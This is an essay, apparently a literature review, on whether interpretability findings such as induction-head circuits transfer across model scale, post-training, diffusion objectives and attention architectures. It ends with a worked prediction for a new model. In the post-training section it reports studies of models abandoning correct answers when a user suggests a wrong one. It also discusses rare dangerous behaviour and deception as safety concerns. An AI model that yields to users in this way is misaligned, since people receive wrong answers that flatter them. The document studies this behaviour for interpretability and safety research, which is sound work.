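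Images supply associations that writers leave out, such as the colour of a ripe banana. They also make repetition harder to define, because many models receive an image as a series of vectors that rarely repeat exactly. Longer contexts contain more repeated pairs of tokens, but also more places a model could wrongly copy from. Records of tool use repeat file names, commands and error messages word for word. They also contain timestamps and identifiers, which don't follow people's preference for round numbers.

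Outsiders can't check most of these guesses, because developers don't disclose the training data. A model's output is a poor substitute for the data, because most released models have had further training that changes how they write. After next-token training alone, randomly sampled output would roughly follow the statistics of the training text.

As a partial remedy, *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to release small "analog" models that outsiders can study. It argues that findings from small models should carry over to large ones because representations become more alike as models grow and capabilities improve smoothly with size. Neither reason is strong. Gröger and colleagues found that the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared once they corrected for chance, and smooth improvement in test scores doesn't show that small and large models use the same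 algorithm. A small model would be more informative if it were trained on the same mixture of data as the large one.

### Larger models and longer training

Some of the most encouraging evidence on model size comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024). In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, they followed several mechanisms through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the task they examined most closely, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

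The mechanism has three steps. First, induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. In most of the models, heads that detect duplicates do this too. A second group of heads then uses this information to direct attention away from "John". Finally, name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes. Individual heads didn't always keep the same function, but the three steps stayed the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after about 30 billion, yet the model still solved the task. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected heads. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the share was generally above 50%, and for the last step it was above 70%.

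All these models learned from the same corpus, so both readings predict the result. Tigges and colleagues suggest that shared data may explain why models of different sizes learned tasks at similar times. They also warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow more varied algorithms.

A finding can carry over to another model only in part, because the same kind of attention head can exist in both models but affect the answer differently. Copy-suppression heads, for example, lower the probability of a name that has already appeared. In the circuit that earlier researchers had described in GPT-2, these heads worked against the correct answer, but in Pythia they helped by suppressing the wrong name.

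### After post-training

Tigges and colleagues studied only next-token training. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning often follow. Because these stages change both the training text and the objective, the disappearance of a mechanism during post-training isn't by itself evidence for either reading.

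Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, for example by writing "I think the answer is B". Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced this behaviour to attention heads that exist before post-training, although it is commonly explained as something models learn in post-training because human raters can prefer agreement. They used multiple-choice questions with four kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. In three models, they reset the output of eight heads to what it had been without the cue. This reversed 69–92% of the switches to the wrong answer, whereas resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

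Base models, which have had only next-token training, mostly followed such cues in plain text. In chat format, most of them rarely answered correctly even without cues, so they had few correct answers to switch from. Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, this model switched to the cued answer at least as often as a version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads that the researchers had found in Meta's chat version of Llama reversed 54–73% of the switches in the model fine-tuned on 200 examples.

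In 12 of 13 comparisons, a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer more after the final reinforcement learning stage than before it. In two of these model pairs, the researchers gave each model the attention patterns that the other had produced in six middle layers. For cues that suggested an answer, this moved the increase 61–73% of the way to the other model's level. The training recipe also mattered, since Meta's chat model was less susceptible than a model that a different team had built on the same base.

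Someone who had studied only the base model could therefore have predicted which heads to examine, but not how often the finished model would give in. Gupta and colleagues also found that the heads contribute only modestly to free-form answers, so even the first prediction may not extend to ordinary conversation. The data reading can explain why the heads form, because an answer stated in a text is likely to come up again. But the experiments didn't remove that regularity from a corpus to test this explanation.

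Induction heads also persist after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters before and after this tuning. The average induction score fell slightly in Llama (0.34 to 0.31) and Mistral (0.54 to 0.50), rose slightly in Gemma (0.45 to 0.48), and stayed at 0.26 in Qwen. These averages are surprisingly high if they cover all heads, because many heads serve other functions and a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.0007 on this test.

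Their head-removal experiment is more convincing. They gave each model 500 random words followed by a repeat of one of them, and recorded the probability the model assigned to the word that had followed it the first time. In the tuned Qwen model, this probability fell from 0.0042 with one induction head removed to 0.0002 with 100 removed. Removing random heads usually raised it.

Instruction tuning changed how Mistral responded to the same prompt. The base model tended to repeat the current word, while the tuned model favoured the word that had followed it earlier. Bajaj and colleagues found this clear change in behaviour even though the average induction score changed only slightly.

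The type of post-training may affect how much of a mechanism survives. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions and looked for the attention heads it used to answer them. Reinforcement learning preserved about 68% of the original circuit's heads, while supervised fine-tuning preserved about 52%.

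Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because the original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads. A random selection as large as the circuit after reinforcement learning would include about 51% of the original heads, and one as large as the circuit after fine-tuning would include about 46%. Reinforcement learning was therefore 17 percentage points above chance and fine-tuning only 6. The difference remains, but "52% preserved" overstates how much of the circuit survived fine-tuning. It would also help to know how closely the results of two searches of the same unchanged model agree.

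Post-training may also add mechanisms. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output, steadily add attention heads for reasoning. Reinforcement learning adds some heads and prunes others during training. Some of the heads counted as new may have existed before post-training in a weaker form that the search didn't detect. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) finds stronger and more varied activity along internal connections when models solve mathematics problems. An inventory of the base model's mechanisms may therefore miss some of what a reasoning model uses.

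### New objectives and architectures

Under the learning reading, a new training objective could remove a mechanism, and masked diffusion models provide a way to test this. A masked diffusion model fills in hidden tokens over several rounds and can use the text on both sides of each gap. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, with diffusion models that other researchers had made by training these two further.

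For each task, they selected the 1,000 internal connections that contributed most to each model's output. They measured how much the two selections overlapped and how deep in the network the important connections lay. The table converts their overlap scores into the approximate number of shared connections.

| Task | Shared connections, Qwen | Shared connections, LLaMA | Average layer, Qwen | Average layer, LLaMA |
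|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 324 | 162 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Choosing a later year | 450 | 102 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 16 | 62 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 367 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

A model can solve the first two tasks by reading from left to right, but the last two require it to consider the whole sequence. Kong and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models largely keep their inherited pathways on the first kind of task and reorganise them on the second. The depth of the computation supports this conclusion better than the overlap in connections does. In both diffusion models, computation moved to much earlier layers on the last two tasks, but the Qwen pair shared more connections when filling gaps than when choosing names. Even the largest overlap was less than half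 of the selected connections.

The conversion also changed the training data, as Kong and colleagues point out, so the objective may not be the only cause. Some attention heads would probably have changed function anyway, since this happens during ordinary training. Still, a finding about how Qwen plans an arithmetic solution would be a poor guide to how its diffusion version does.

Architecture can affect findings about individual attention heads even when the training objective stays the same. In multi-head attention, each head has its own keys and values, the vectors it uses to decide where to attend and what to copy. In grouped-query attention, several heads share them to save memory. Usama and Chang found that intervening on the most influential head changed 43–63% of answers in multi-head models but 20% in grouped-query models. They warn that findings from older models may not carry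 over to newer ones that use grouped-query attention.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) also finds that attention design matters more than size, but the pattern is the opposite. On its three tasks, circuits in grouped-query models were concentrated in one or two heads, while those in multi-head models were spread over tens to hundreds. The two papers use different tasks and methods, so both results could be correct. Until someone reconciles them, they are little help in predicting how a circuit will be laid out in an untested model.

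A new design can also make a known mechanism more important. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examined models that gain layers during training and models that apply the same layers repeatedly. When the researchers removed many induction heads, both kinds lost more of their ability to use context than an ordinary transformer did. This suggests that findings about induction heads may carry over to new designs, although all of these models still use attention.

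### Rare data and unfamiliar situations

Copying repeated phrases helps a model predict almost every long document, so we can be fairly confident that the next model will have a copying mechanism. Safety researchers worry more about behaviour that may come from a few unusual documents, from post-training, or from situations unlike anything in the training text. Predictions based on common text statistics are least reliable for this behaviour.

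Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in a million. A researcher who checks an explanation of the model on 3,000 random prompts has about a 0.3% chance of including one of those prompts, but a service that handles a billion prompts a day would receive about a thousand of them each day.

Trott suggests that a mechanism is more likely to generalise if its function concerns the tokens a model works with, as copying does, and clearly helps with the training objective. Deception is a poor candidate by this standard, because people define it by intentions and beliefs and it has no obvious link to predicting the next token. But worrying behaviour can depend on ordinary mechanisms. Gupta and colleagues studied heads that formed during next-token training and became active in conversation after only a little assistant training.

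Some interpretability researchers object more broadly to explanations that refer to a particular distribution of text, because they want to know whether a model will be safe outside that distribution, where such explanations may fail. Similarly, a biologist studying two proteins that compete for the same binding site could record which one usually blocks the other in healthy cells, or measure how strongly each one binds. The record is enough for ordinary cells, but only the measurements help predict what will happen in a cell with an unusual amount of one protein.

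The same problem arises when researchers study a model on too narrow a range of inputs. One researcher studied how language models do arithmetic by giving them only arithmetic expressions, and found clear patterns. But the same components often did mostly other things on the full range of training text.

The objection applies less to induction heads than it may seem to, because they work even on random tokens. An explanation of why a mechanism formed can refer to a particular data distribution even if the description of how it works does not. So the data reading could be correct about why induction heads formed, and the description of how they work could still hold on other data. A defender of narrow studies can add that networks are too complicated to understand all at once, and that researchers need examples of a network at work to form any hypothesis about it. Those are good reasons to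 begin with a narrow range of inputs, but not to study only those inputs.

Another reply is that findings don't need to carry over if automated tools can study each new model from scratch. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to this position, arguing that frontier models differ so much in data and design that each needs its own analysis. It adds that such analysis is difficult and costly, which limits what researchers can do at present. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) considers it an open question whether automated circuit searches are reliable and complete at frontier scale.

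Automation also raises the question of whether results on one model carry over to another. Researchers check their tools mainly on small models, where they can verify the results by hand, and then have to assume that the tools work on large ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls that uncertain. Studying each model afresh doesn't solve the problem of rare prompts either, because an automated search also needs inputs to run on. Findings from earlier models remain useful as hypotheses, since testing for a known mechanism takes less work than searching for an unknown one.

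### A worked prediction for induction heads

Suppose a developer plans to train a transformer with dozens of layers to predict the next token. The training data will be 60% web text, 25% synthetic text and 15% records of tool use. Will the model form induction heads?

The relevant statistic is how often pairs of adjacent tokens recur within a passage. Suppose a short tool record reads "open file A; read file A; close file A;" and every word and semicolon is one token. Six of the twelve tokens have occurred before, so the frequency is 0.5. Four of those six are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.67. These values are well above the boundary that Aoyama and colleagues fitted, although that boundary is a poor guide to real corpora.

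For the whole mixture, a simpler measure is the share of 64-token passages that contain a repeated pair. In Aoyama and colleagues' test on natural English, only a share of 30% was too low for induction heads. The developer could draw 1,000 random passages from each source and count. With invented results of 55% for web text, 50% for synthetic text and 95% for tool records,

share in the mixture = 0.60 × 55% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.15 × 95% ≈ 60%

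The sampling error is about 2 percentage points, so the mixture is well above 30%. The estimate is also conservative, because the model will process passages much longer than 64 tokens.

The learner resembles models that have formed induction heads before, since it has attention, more than two layers and the usual objective. It is probably larger than any model that Aoyama and colleagues measured, but size made no detectable difference among those, so on the relative view the prediction would be a modest extrapolation.

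The prediction is that induction heads will form, and Aoyama and colleagues' formula also gives a time. With 2,048 passages per update and 8,192 tokens per passage, the heads should appear after about 130 updates, or 2.1 billion tokens. The predicted time could easily be wrong, because the number of passages and their length are both outside the range they used to fit the formula. Before training starts, the developer should write down what would count as failure, such as no head with a prefix-matching score above 0.5 after 10 billion tokens.

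To test the timing, the developer has to save early checkpoints of the model. Aoyama and colleagues note that the first published checkpoint of OLMo comes after 4 billion tokens, probably too late to catch the onset. At each checkpoint, the developer calculates every head's prefix-matching score. Removing the highest-scoring heads should then impair copying more than removing random ones. The developer should repeat both tests after each stage of post-training, in plain text and in chat format, because post-training can change how a model uses existing heads.

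If the heads form, the developer has good reason to apply existing findings about them to the new model. Both readings predict this result, so it wouldn't favour either. If the heads don't form, the developer should first check whether the sampled passages were representative. If they were, and the model can still copy random sequences, it probably uses another mechanism, as Mamba does. If it can't copy them, repetition that was sufficient in earlier models was not sufficient in this one, and the claim about induction heads must be narrowed.

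Outsiders can't carry out most of this procedure on a closed model because they have neither the training data nor the weights. They can check whether the model continues a repeated random sequence, but success would show only that it copies, not that it uses induction heads.
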